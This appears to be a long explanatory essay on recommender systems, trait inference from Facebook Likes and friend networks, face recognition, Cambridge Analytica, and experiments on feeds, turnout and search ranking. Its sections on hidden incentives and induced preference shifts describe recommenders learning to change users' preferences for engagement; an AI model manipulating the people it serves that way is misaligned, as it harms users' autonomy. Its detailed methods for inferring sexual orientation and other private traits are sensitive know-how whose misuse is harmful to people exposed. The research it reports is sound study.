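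Holding attention was therefore a stated aim by 2012 at the latest, so the general ability was planned from then on. But the engineers only set a target, measured in minutes, and left the system to find ways to meet it.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described the system four years later. By then it had about a billion adjustable numbers, and YouTube had trained it on hundreds of billions of examples, according to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). It worked in two stages. In the first, a descendant of collaborative filtering, a neural network gave each video a position in an abstract space. It averaged the positions of the videos a user had watched, combined the result with other facts such as past searches and location, and picked a few hundred nearby videos out of millions. A second network then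 scored these candidates by expected watch time.

The scoring uses an adjustment to logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of an event. The odds of a click are the number of showings that led to a click divided by the number that did not. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* sets out the adjustment, which is to give each click a weight equal to the time watched and each non-click a weight of 1. For a video with N showings and k clicks, the method then estimates

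adjusted odds = (total time watched) / (N − k)

In 1,000 showings, video A gets 100 clicks and 200 minutes of viewing, so its adjusted odds are 200/900, or 0.22. Video B gets 40 clicks and 600 minutes, so its adjusted odds are 600/960, or 0.63. These are close to the true averages of 0.2 and 0.6 minutes per showing, and they get closer as clicks become rarer.

### What viewing time leaves out

Goodrow said that after YouTube began ranking videos by watch time, most of those with misleading pictures and titles began to disappear. But watch time counts 15 minutes spent learning to cook a dish the same as 15 minutes spent on a video the viewer regrets. The 2016 paper acknowledged that YouTube rarely observes "the ground truth of user satisfaction". A ranking that rewards minutes will favour both kinds of video and give uploaders a reason to make more of both.

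YouTube later conceded this too, in an account whose author spent over a decade building the system and admits to having stayed up late watching random videos. The company now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer surveys, so a model predicts their ratings. A company spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction".

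Predicted satisfaction is a better proxy but still an imperfect one, because, as YouTube notes, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For such material, YouTube uses human evaluators' judgements to train another model that ranks doubtful videos lower. YouTube also reports, with few details of the test, that when it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving them alone. If so, the earlier ranking had not been maximizing watch time, perhaps because it gave too little weight to people who watched a lurid video and then left the site. The rankings matter because many people follow them. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2018), 81% of YouTube's users said they at least occasionally watched the videos it suggested, and 15% said they did so regularly.

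Facebook's *Showing Better Videos* (2014) announced that the News Feed would begin to consider how long people watched a video, in addition to likes, comments and shares. Facebook's *Updating How We Account For Video Completion Rates* (2017) refined this measure because finishing a long video takes more commitment than finishing a short one.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would start to favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations between friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. One reason for the change was research linking passive scrolling to lower well-being. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents copied by former product manager Frances Haugen, that the company had also wanted to reverse a decline in commenting and sharing.

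According to the Journal, Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. A feed can rank posts with these points by multiplying the chance of each response by its points and adding the results. If a holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a substantial comment, it scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.005 × 30 = 0.35. If a post that starts a political quarrel has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a substantial comment, it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.03 × 30 = 0.95. The political post ranks higher because hostile comments earn as many points as friendly ones.

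Facebook's staff found something similar in practice. In memos described by the Journal, they reported that publishers and political parties were turning toward outrage because it now spread further. One Polish party said its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They proposed giving less weight to predicted reshares, and Facebook did so for political and health content, but Zuckerberg resisted a wider change that would reduce interactions. The company replied that partisan division in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

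That reply is partly fair, and a party has reasons to blame an algorithm for its own tone. A later change is better evidence, because it altered the formula itself. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that in September 2020 Facebook had cut the weight of the angry emoji, once five times that of a like, to zero. Facebook's data scientists then found less misinformation and less disturbing content in people's feeds, and no drop in activity. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now combines many predictions, including whether a post is problematic, into a "relevance score".

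### Recommendations create their own training data

People can only click on what they see, and a recommender system determines much of that. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting feedback loop. Users' choices become training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices train the next version. If a system shows someone a lot of football, they will probably watch some of it, and the next model will be trained on more evidence that they like football.

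Feedback can distort results even when nobody trains a model. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the 2006 MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists. When the site listed songs by number of downloads, early favourites moved up the list, where more people noticed them and pushed them higher. A few songs took most of the downloads, but the top songs differed between copies of the same setup. A song's quality, as judged by a group who could not see the download counts, did not predict its popularity well.

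A trained system adds a second effect because it adjusts to each person. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a mathematical study in which a recommender with perfect accuracy quickly narrowed its users' interests. Some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing. They also describe a simulation of predictive policing in which software kept sending officers to districts with many recorded crimes, where the officers recorded more crimes because they were there. The researchers corrected this by giving less weight to crimes from districts the software had already chosen.

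Data on the feedback loop in real platforms is scarce. Pedreschi and colleagues note that the available datasets usually record what people chose, but not what the system had recommended just before or how often the company retrained it. Without that information, outsiders can't easily tell whether people already had a taste or acquired it on the site.

### Can a system gain by changing its users?

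In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system trained to maximize clicks can succeed either by finding items that suit the user's preferences or by changing those preferences so that the user becomes more predictable. He suggested that such a system might push people toward extreme political views, since people who hold them may be easier to predict.

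Whether a system would do this depends on how its builders train it. Suppose video X will hold a viewer for 10 minutes today and leave their tastes alone, so that they watch for another 10 minutes tomorrow. Video Y will hold them for only 8 minutes today but get them interested in a long series, so that they watch for 15 minutes tomorrow. A system trained on immediate viewing chooses X, by 10 to 8. One trained on the total chooses Y, by 23 to 20. In symbols, the first maximizes the expected value of r(t), the engagement that follows the recommendation made at time t, and the second maximizes the expected value of

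r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

The later terms depend on the user's state, which today's recommendation can alter. The second kind of training therefore rewards changes in the user whenever recommendations can change people and some kinds of people are more engaged than others, even if nobody asks for those changes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether engineers can avoid the problem by training only on immediate results. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's score. It is hidden if the training method never leads the system to learn that behaviour, and revealed if the method would lead the system to learn it given enough data and capacity. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect, for example because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

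In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Defecting always gained it half a point in the current round and lost it a full point in the next. A program trained only on the current round should always defect, and ordinary ones nearly always did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The scoring rule stayed the same, but large groups of programs now often cooperated. Programs that had cooperated earlier were benefiting from it when the outer loop compared scores, so the loop kept them. A different learning method failed the test even without an outer loop, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

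Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked it. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. In the simple games, the researchers had moved each program between copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from its own earlier moves. That remedy worked in the games but not on the news site.

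Commercial systems have something like an outer loop, in which the company adjusts the model based on its results. YouTube's 2016 model predicted viewing for one showing at a time, but the paper describing it, as quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), says that the ranking objective was "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results". In an A/B test, a company gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. If it keeps the version with more viewing over several weeks, it may select for lasting effects on users that the model was not built to predict. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about retraining and tuning in general. It adds that several platforms appeared to be considering a move to long-term objectives, originally in part to reduce clickbait, and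 that this would reward slower and less visible kinds of influence.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference in a simulation. Each simulated user had a preference, represented as a direction on a circle. All users started near the same point, but those whose preferences lay in two other regions behaved more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers trained one system on immediate engagement and another on long-term engagement. They then scored the recommendations against the preferences users had at the time, the ones they had started with, and the ones they would have developed if they had seen random items.

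| Training | Score by current preferences | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but it changed users' preferences so much that their original selves would have found its recommendations worthless. The short-term system also changed preferences, though less, so a recommender can influence users even without an incentive to do so. Penalizing the long-term system for these changes largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, but a company probably would not.

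These results show that certain kinds of training create the incentive, but not that any deployed system has acted on it, because the researchers wrote the rules by which simulated users change. Krueger and colleagues say that users in their news site shift "by construction", and the 2022 paper says that its setup was chosen so that the long-term system would act on its incentives. Real people may be harder to influence, or may change for other reasons, such as events in the news. A real system may also lack the data to learn which recommendations change people over months.

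Experiments on live platforms would be better evidence, but companies rarely share the results of the many they run, according to Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*. People in a control group also see what their friends in the other group post, so the control group is never fully isolated from the treatment. According to the 2023 paper on manipulation, it is plausible that live systems have learned simple one-step tricks, such as favouring posts that make people angry, since companies have had to demote such posts deliberately. But the same pattern could arise because these posts spread through networks anyway. Outside audits and experiments on opinions have tested some of these effects more directly.

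### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A recommender system can serve people badly without changing them. Lerman's 2026 paper defines "functional misalignment" as a systematic mismatch between the observable behaviour a system optimizes and the human goals its predictions are supposed to serve. She attributes it to three mechanisms. First, quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so behavioural data mostly records those reactions. Second, feedback loops amplify whatever the system has picked up. Third, these effects combine across millions of users into large-scale results such as hostility between political groups.

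Lerman argues that collecting more data will not help, because additional clicks contain the same bias. Better predictions may make things worse, because the system's task is to maximize engagement. Transparency is not enough either, because people who know how a feed exploits their reactions still have those reactions. She concludes that some values require limits on optimization itself, and that adding them to an engagement formula won't protect them.

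The paper is an argument and reports no new data. Its first mechanism is the most convincing, and the histories of YouTube and Facebook fit it well. The link to outcomes such as adolescent depression is much weaker, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute the causal effect. She also seems too pessimistic about adjusting the formula. She cites a large field experiment from 2026 in which alternative rankings modestly reduced polarization without much loss of engagement, and Facebook's change to the angry emoji was this kind of adjustment.

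### Who controls the system?

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) argue in *The social turn of artificial intelligence* that the recommender is only one component of a social machine, in which people carry out some of the subtasks while an infrastructure controls how they interact. One of their examples is the ESP game, in which two strangers looking at the same picture score points by guessing the word the other will type. The players want to win, and the system as a whole produces accurate labels for pictures from their guesses, even if none of them knows it.

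They define an agent as anything that can choose among actions that affect its environment. It is autonomous if its internal state and past interactions determine its choices, and goal-driven if those choices achieve some outcome better than random ones would. They argue that a video platform and its users together meet all these conditions, because the platform selects videos according to what millions of people did before and keeps people watching longer than a random selection would. On this account, the agent is the whole system, since the software could not do this without the users' choices. No user can control it, because someone who resolves never to click on a misleading title changes only one person's data among billions of records.

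This definition of an agent is broad enough that a thermostat arguably satisfies it. It is useful because it separates the system's goals from those of the people in it, who may want to find one video and then stop watching.

One objection is that executives control the system, since they choose its objective and can change it. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time in a single day, even though its views fell by a fifth, and Facebook changed the value it assigned to an angry emoji. Cristianini and colleagues partly concede this by writing that a recommender pursues an "externally set goal", but they conclude that such systems may pursue goals their designers did not set.

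Both claims can be true, because executives control the formula more directly than its results. Facebook's managers wanted to encourage conversation, but they also got a good deal of quarrelling. Cristianini and colleagues point out that designers can reliably produce a chosen overall result only in a few special cases, such as auctions, where they can calculate what self-interested participants will do. Nobody has a general method for doing this in a social network. This excuses the managers only until someone measures the result. Facebook's staff were reporting the problem by 2019, and from then on the company was choosing between accepting a known side effect and losing interactions.

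## How did social networks come to infer what people had not told them?

A social network starts with more information about its users than a search engine does, because people fill in profiles and name their friends. They also leave out a good deal, but since about 2009 researchers have shown that what users and their friends disclose often reveals some of it.

### What the Like button was for

In the summer of 2007, Facebook had 30 million users, who could respond to a friend's post only by commenting. Fast Company Middle East's *The inside story of how Facebook designed the like button* reports that the product manager Leah Pearlman found this inefficient, since popular posts collected long strings of one- or two-word comments. Facebook's engineers were soon working on a button, but Zuckerberg resisted it for nearly two years, according to Fortune (2025). Martin Reeves, who co-wrote a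 book about the button, says in the Arizona Daily Star that Zuckerberg feared it would look trivial and "cheapen the service". The New Statesman (2015) reports that he also worried people would comment and repost less. When the button launched on 9 February 2009, Pearlman's announcement compared it to rating something.

These arguments were about clutter and conversation, not about what a Like might reveal about the person who clicked. But people came to use the button on pages for bands, films, shops and political causes as well as on friends' posts, and each click left a record.

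### Predicting private traits from Likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested how much such records reveal about people. Their data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that Stillwell owned, which gave people psychological tests and asked whether researchers could use their profiles. The sample was 58,466 American volunteers, with an average of 170 Likes each.

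The researchers began with a huge table that had a row for each person, a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and a 1 wherever a person had clicked. Nearly all the cells were empty. They used singular-value decomposition, a standard way of compressing such tables, to replace the columns with 100 "components". Each component is a weighted mixture of Likes that tend to occur together, so a fan of one rapper and a fan of another get similar scores even if they have no Like in common. The researchers then fitted an equation for each trait, such as

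age = α + β1 × C1 + β2 × C2 + … + β100 × C100

where C1 to C100 are a person's scores on the components and the program chooses α and the βs to fit the data. For yes-or-no traits they used logistic regression, and for a few traits with little data they used only 30 components. They fitted the equations on nine-tenths of the people, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test.

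| Two groups to tell apart | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| African American and white | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| Single or not; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 65% to 73% |
| Parents separated or together until the person was 21 | 60% |

For traits measured on a scale, the researchers reported correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life, the lowest.

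Most of these predictions did not depend on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay group, so the program relied on popular pages such as "Britney Spears", which each shifted the odds slightly. One of the best predictors of high intelligence was Liking "Curly Fries", and Kosinski and colleagues had no explanation for it. A user who avoids Liking obviously revealing pages may therefore still disclose a lot.

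The researchers took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field on people's profiles, so every man they counted as gay had said so on Facebook. They could not measure how well the method works on gay men who keep their orientation secret, who may also be careful about what they Like.

### Why 88% does not identify anyone

The percentages in the table are easy to misread. The 88% means that if you pick one gay man and one straight man at random, the program gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. In real life, people don't come in pairs known to contain one gay man and one straight man.

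Suppose someone runs the program on 10,000 men, of whom 430 are gay (4.3%, as in the sample) and 9,570 are straight. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, a program with 88% accuracy can be set to flag about 80% of the gay men, but it will also wrongly flag about 20% of the straight men.

| | Gay | Straight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 344 | 1,914 | 2,258 |
| Not flagged | 86 | 7,656 | 7,742 |

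Only 344 of the 2,258 flagged men, or 15%, are gay. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of the straight men would flag about 96 of them and 109 gay men. About half of the flagged men would then be gay, but the test would miss three-quarters of the gay men. The search-log screen for pancreatic cancer had the same problem, more severely, because the disease is much rarer.

How much this matters depends on the use. For an advertiser, a list on which 15% of the men are gay is more useful than one on which 4.3% are, and the errors cost little. In a country that punishes homosexuality, the 1,914 straight men on the list would be in danger too. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could threaten someone's freedom or life "even if incorrect".

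### Do computers judge personality better than friends do?

Two years later, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared the same kind of program's personality judgments with people's. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had answered a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The program's estimates from Likes correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for estimates by their Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the program needed ten Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse, while the average user had about 227.

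The comparison favoured the program in some ways. The researchers had fitted it to thousands of people's questionnaire answers and then scored it on how well it predicted more of them. The friends had no such practice, and they filled in a form of only ten items. But the program's estimates also predicted outside facts such as drug use and physical health better than the friends' did, and for some outcomes better than the person's own answers. So its estimates reflected more than people's habits in filling in questionnaires.

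Later work has mostly found weaker links between digital footprints and personality. A meta-analysis, *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (2018), found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson's *Digital data and personality* (2024) found an average of 0.30 over 42 studies of computer predictions, whereas human judges scored between 0.38 and 0.57 depending on the trait. The human judges were more accurate on those figures, although the two groups of studies did not involve the same individuals. In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) conclude that digital footprints predict only about 5% of the variation in personality, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. The equivalent figure for the 2015 result would be 31%. They also conclude that reported accuracy depends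 mainly on how rigorous the study was.

Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, studied a separate sample of 601 Italians with ten years of Likes. Open people Liked more artistic pages and extraverts Liked more nightclubs, but the average correlations with single interests were only about 0.10 to 0.15. Agreeableness and emotional stability had no notable links to interests. These numbers don't directly contradict the earlier studies, because a program that combines many interests would do better than any single one. *A prediction-focused approach to personality modeling* notes that the myPersonality database went offline in 2018, so new researchers cannot simply rerun those studies.

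The doubts are about personality, whereas the much stronger results for ethnicity, gender and party don't depend on a questionnaire. Other private facts can also be inferred. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43.

### What friends give away

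People tend to befriend others like themselves, so a list of someone's friends is evidence about that person. In 2007 two MIT students, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, tested this on 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network for a class on ethics and law. They published the results in 2009. According to FlowingData, they found that gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did. They also built a program that predicted a man's sexual orientation from his friends' orientations, though they could not verify all of its predictions, according to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook*.

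In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) ran a much larger test on Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. The Internet Archive had saved its public pages, including 3.4 million usable profiles. About a million of these users had said whether they were interested in men, women or both. The researchers hid some of the answers and had a program guess them, mainly from the profiles of people up to three friendships away. They then varied how many people's answers the program could use.

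Their measure of success was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so a program that is right 60% of the time where chance would give 50% scores 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. As more people disclosed their orientation, κ rose for those who had not. The increase was 12 times as steep for gay men as for straight men. Gay men who kept quiet therefore lost the most privacy when others spoke up. Lesbians were mostly safe from this particular method. When the program labelled a woman a lesbian it was right up to 60% of the time, but it found only 2 to 4% of them.

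Sarigol and colleagues also asked what a network could infer about people who had never joined. They knew the order in which users had signed up, so they treated the later ones as outsiders and gave the program only the links that earlier users would have revealed by uploading their contact lists. Predictions improved as the network grew, but they would not reliably expose a given outsider. In one setting, the program correctly guessed both the gender and orientation of 52% of outsiders who had at least one friend inside. Since 47% of the users who had disclosed an orientation were straight men, a program that guessed "straight man" every time might have done nearly as well.

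In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) found that network size and contact sharing multiply each other's effect on privacy leaks. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) could often work out from members' email contacts even whether two non-members knew each other.

Garcia told Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* that none of this means platforms are building such profiles. But platforms have held some of the data needed to build them. Sarigol and colleagues recount that a bug in 2013 exposed email addresses and phone numbers that Facebook had gathered from other users' contact lists. Facebook officials replied that its members had submitted the data voluntarily. That was true of the members who uploaded their contacts, but the people on those lists had not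 agreed to it.

Individual consent fails for a second reason, which applies even to people whose friends disclose nothing about them. A program learns the link between Likes and traits from volunteers, and anyone who has the program can then apply it to the Likes of people who never volunteered. Data from the 58,466 people in the 2013 study were enough to build such a program. If one user refuses to take part, the program is built with one fewer person's data and barely changes.

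A widely repeated figure seems to go further. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each mentioned most, and concluded that friends' posts alone provide 95% of the achievable accuracy in predicting someone. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) repeats the finding. But the thing predicted was the person's next word, not a trait, and the figures are theoretical ceilings that no program had reached:

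| Text used | Highest possible accuracy for the next word |
|---|---|
| The person's own posts and their friends' | 64.0% |
| Friends' posts only | 60.8% |
| Posts by strangers | 51.2% |

The 95% is 60.8 divided by 64.0. By the same calculation, strangers' posts provide 80%, because everyone who writes English uses many of the same words in the same order. Friends' posts add about ten percentage points over strangers' posts, measured before the division.

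### From photo tags to face recognition

Facebook began letting users tag friends in photographs in 2005, so that people could find pictures of each other. Each tag attached a name to a face, and Facebook soon had one of the largest collections of labelled faces in the world without paying anyone to label them. By 2011 it was using the collection to suggest names for faces in new photographs, so by then, if not earlier, it was recognising faces deliberately.

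In 2014 Yaniv Taigman and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, described a far better system called DeepFace. They trained a neural network on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 Facebook users. The software used a 3D model to turn each face to the front, then reduced it to a list of numbers. If the lists for two photographs were close, the software classified them as the same person. It was right 97.35% of the time on a standard test, compared with about 97.5% for people.

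Comparing two photographs is much easier than searching for one face among millions. If a system wrongly matches 3% of strangers, a search through a million of them produces 30,000 false matches. Later neural networks made few enough errors for such searches to be practical. Clearview AI, a New York startup, copied photographs from Facebook and other websites without permission and sold police a service that takes a picture of a face and returns other pictures of it, with links to where they appeared. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times revealed this in January 2020, when the company had about three billion images. It has since advertised more than 50 billion. Facebook and other platforms told it to stop, but they had put the photographs where anyone could copy them.

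Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit by users in Illinois, which requires consent for collecting face data. In November 2021 it announced it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face records. Meta returned to the technology in 2024 for narrower purposes, such as catching scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces. Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States, and in 2025 a court approved a settlement that gave the people in the database a 23% stake in the company. European regulators have fined Clearview repeatedly, and in October 2025 a British tribunal ruled that UK data-protection law applies to the company. US police and immigration authorities were still using Clearview that year.

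### Cambridge Analytica

In 2018 newspapers reported that a British political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had used data on tens of millions of Facebook users to profile American voters. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, seized the firm's computers and examined 700 terabytes of material. It reported its findings in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

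The data came through Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used his app, "thisisyourdigitallife", which offered a personality quiz. Facebook at the time also let an app collect data on its users' friends, unless those friends had changed their privacy settings. By Facebook's estimate, the app collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 for every person who installed it. Kogan had the friends' Likes, not just their friendships, so he could fit a model to the people who took the quiz and use it to predict the traits of those who hadn't, much as in the 2013 study.

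Facebook announced tighter rules in April 2014. In May it rejected Kogan's request for extended access but let his app keep running through a grace period. In June his company, GSR, signed a contract to supply Cambridge Analytica's parent, SCL. GSR eventually passed on data about roughly 30 million US voters. Staff matched these people by name, date of birth and location with voter files and commercial data the firm had bought. Each resulting record included a person's name, address, predicted personality, likely party and how often they voted. Further models scored everyone for partisanship and other traits, and grouped similar people as possible targets for advertising.

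The ICO found little that was special about SCL's methods. The firm mostly used free, widely available software, and tried different models to see which predicted best, which is ordinary practice. SCL claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The models had some success with people whose data the firm had used to build them, but their accuracy was "likely much lower" for anyone else. Some employees doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public.

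The regulator could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data, though it suspected some use in the 2016 presidential election. It concluded that the data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because Kogan had supplied data about American voters. Facebook paid a fine of £500,000. SCL was fined £18,000 for failing to comply with an enforcement notice, and its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running companies for seven years.

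A former member of the parliamentary committee that had asked for the findings complained in Byline Times (2020) that this was a letter "limited in scope" and not a full report. The evidence also had gaps, because several senior figures refused interviews and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. But the description of the methods rests on the firm's own code and emails, and it makes the firm look less capable than its salesmen claimed.

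### Inferring is not persuading

Much of the alarm about Cambridge Analytica came from treating two abilities as one. Psychological targeting requires a reasonably accurate guess at someone's personality and a message that works better on people with that personality. Even if the message works, errors in the guess reduce the benefit. Suppose tailoring a message to people's true personalities would win ten extra votes per thousand, and the benefit rises in proportion to the trait. With guesses that correlate at 0.22 with the truth, tailoring would win about two extra votes per thousand.

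Perla and colleagues examined both guessing people's personalities and tailoring messages to them across 41 studies. They found that the tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour, and that the combined effect of guessing and tailoring was close to zero after they allowed for flaws in the studies. This average covers only personality tailoring, not campaigns that choose their targets by party, age or address, or the influence of rankings and feeds, which separate experiments have tested.

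The ability to infer things about people can do harm even without the ability to persuade them. For example, an employer can reject someone because of a predicted trait, and the police can arrest someone because of a face match.

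## How much can rankings and feeds change what people think and do?

Messages tailored to people's personalities have almost no effect, but search engines and feeds influence people in a different way, by selecting what they see. Their influence could mean holding people's attention so that they stay on the site, changing their behaviour so that they do something they would not otherwise have done, such as vote, or changing their beliefs about a candidate, an issue or the other party. Discussions often conflate these three effects, but the evidence is much stronger for holding attention than for changing behaviour or beliefs.

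The best evidence comes from randomized experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different rankings and then compare the groups. Many of these experiments report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### Attention

In autumn 2020, academics working with Meta recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, they replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that users with chronological feeds spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram.

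A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, also tested the opposite switch, from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that 82% of people who made this switch used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological feed.

Feed algorithms keep people on a platform longer, as their builders intend. But people with the chronological feed still spent about four-fifths as much time on Facebook as people with the ranked feed, so most of the time these users spent there did not depend on the ranking.

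### Votes and moods

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message at the top of their feeds. It encouraged them to vote, linked to polling place information, and included an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 others got the message without the faces, and a similar number got no message.

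Because people can click the button without voting, Robert Bond and colleagues measured turnout by matching 6.3 million users to public voting records. In their results, published in *Nature* in 2012, turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The version without faces had no effect on turnout, so the influence seems to have come from the friends.

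The researchers estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, including votes by recipients' friends, or about one for every 177 people who got the message with faces. This estimate is rough, partly because effects on friends are harder to measure than effects on recipients. The 0.39-point effect also had a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or nearly twice as large. A repeat during the 2012 presidential election again found higher turnout among recipients and their close friends.

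An effect this small can still matter in a close election. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes. A message sent to everyone brings out supporters of both parties, but the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that a platform could send it to only one side, which he called "digital gerrymandering". If a platform showed the message to two million supporters of one party in a single state, an effect of 0.39 percentage points would give that party 7,800 extra votes. The platform would need to know which party each user supports, which it can often infer from Likes.

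The second famous Facebook experiment concerned moods. For one week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues altered the feeds of 689,003 people. For some, the software randomly left out a share of friends' posts with positive words, and for others it left out posts with negative words. The researchers then counted emotional words in these people's own posts.

In a 2014 Facebook study by Kramer and colleagues, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers argued that even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's scale. But changing one word each for a million people is very different from noticeably changing the moods of a thousand, even if the totals match. The study also measured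 only words, and people may adjust their tone to fit their friends' posts without feeling any different.

The experiment became notorious because Facebook had not specifically asked the users whether they wanted to take part, and the journal published an expression of concern. Facebook built the feed to show users news of their friends, but the feed also gave the company a way to influence them, which both experiments used deliberately. By 2010, Facebook's staff were measuring how much the feed could change what users did.

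### The order of search results

In 1996, users of the LASER search engine clicked results near the top of the list regardless of what they were. The psychologist Robert Epstein later asked whether this habit could change how people vote. He and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on the question in 2015, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to a US Senate committee.

The largest American experiment used 2,100 people who knew almost nothing about the candidates in Australia's 2010 election, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. They read short biographies and said how they would vote. They then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and said again how they would vote. Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed.

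| Order of results (700 people each) | Votes for Gillard before | Votes for Gillard after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages favouring Gillard first | 317 | 489 | +172 |
| Pages favouring Abbott first | 316 | 228 | −88 |
| Neither favoured | 333 | 377 | +44 |

In the third group, which saw no biased order, Gillard still gained 44 votes, perhaps because the pages made a better case for her. Compared with that group, she got 128 more votes when the order favoured her and 132 fewer when it favoured Abbott. The order therefore moved 18 to 19% of people in either direction, after about five minutes of searching.

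Only 8.6% of people in the two biased groups showed any awareness of the bias, which the researchers had disguised by swapping the third result with one from near the bottom of the list. Those who did notice shifted at least as much as the others.

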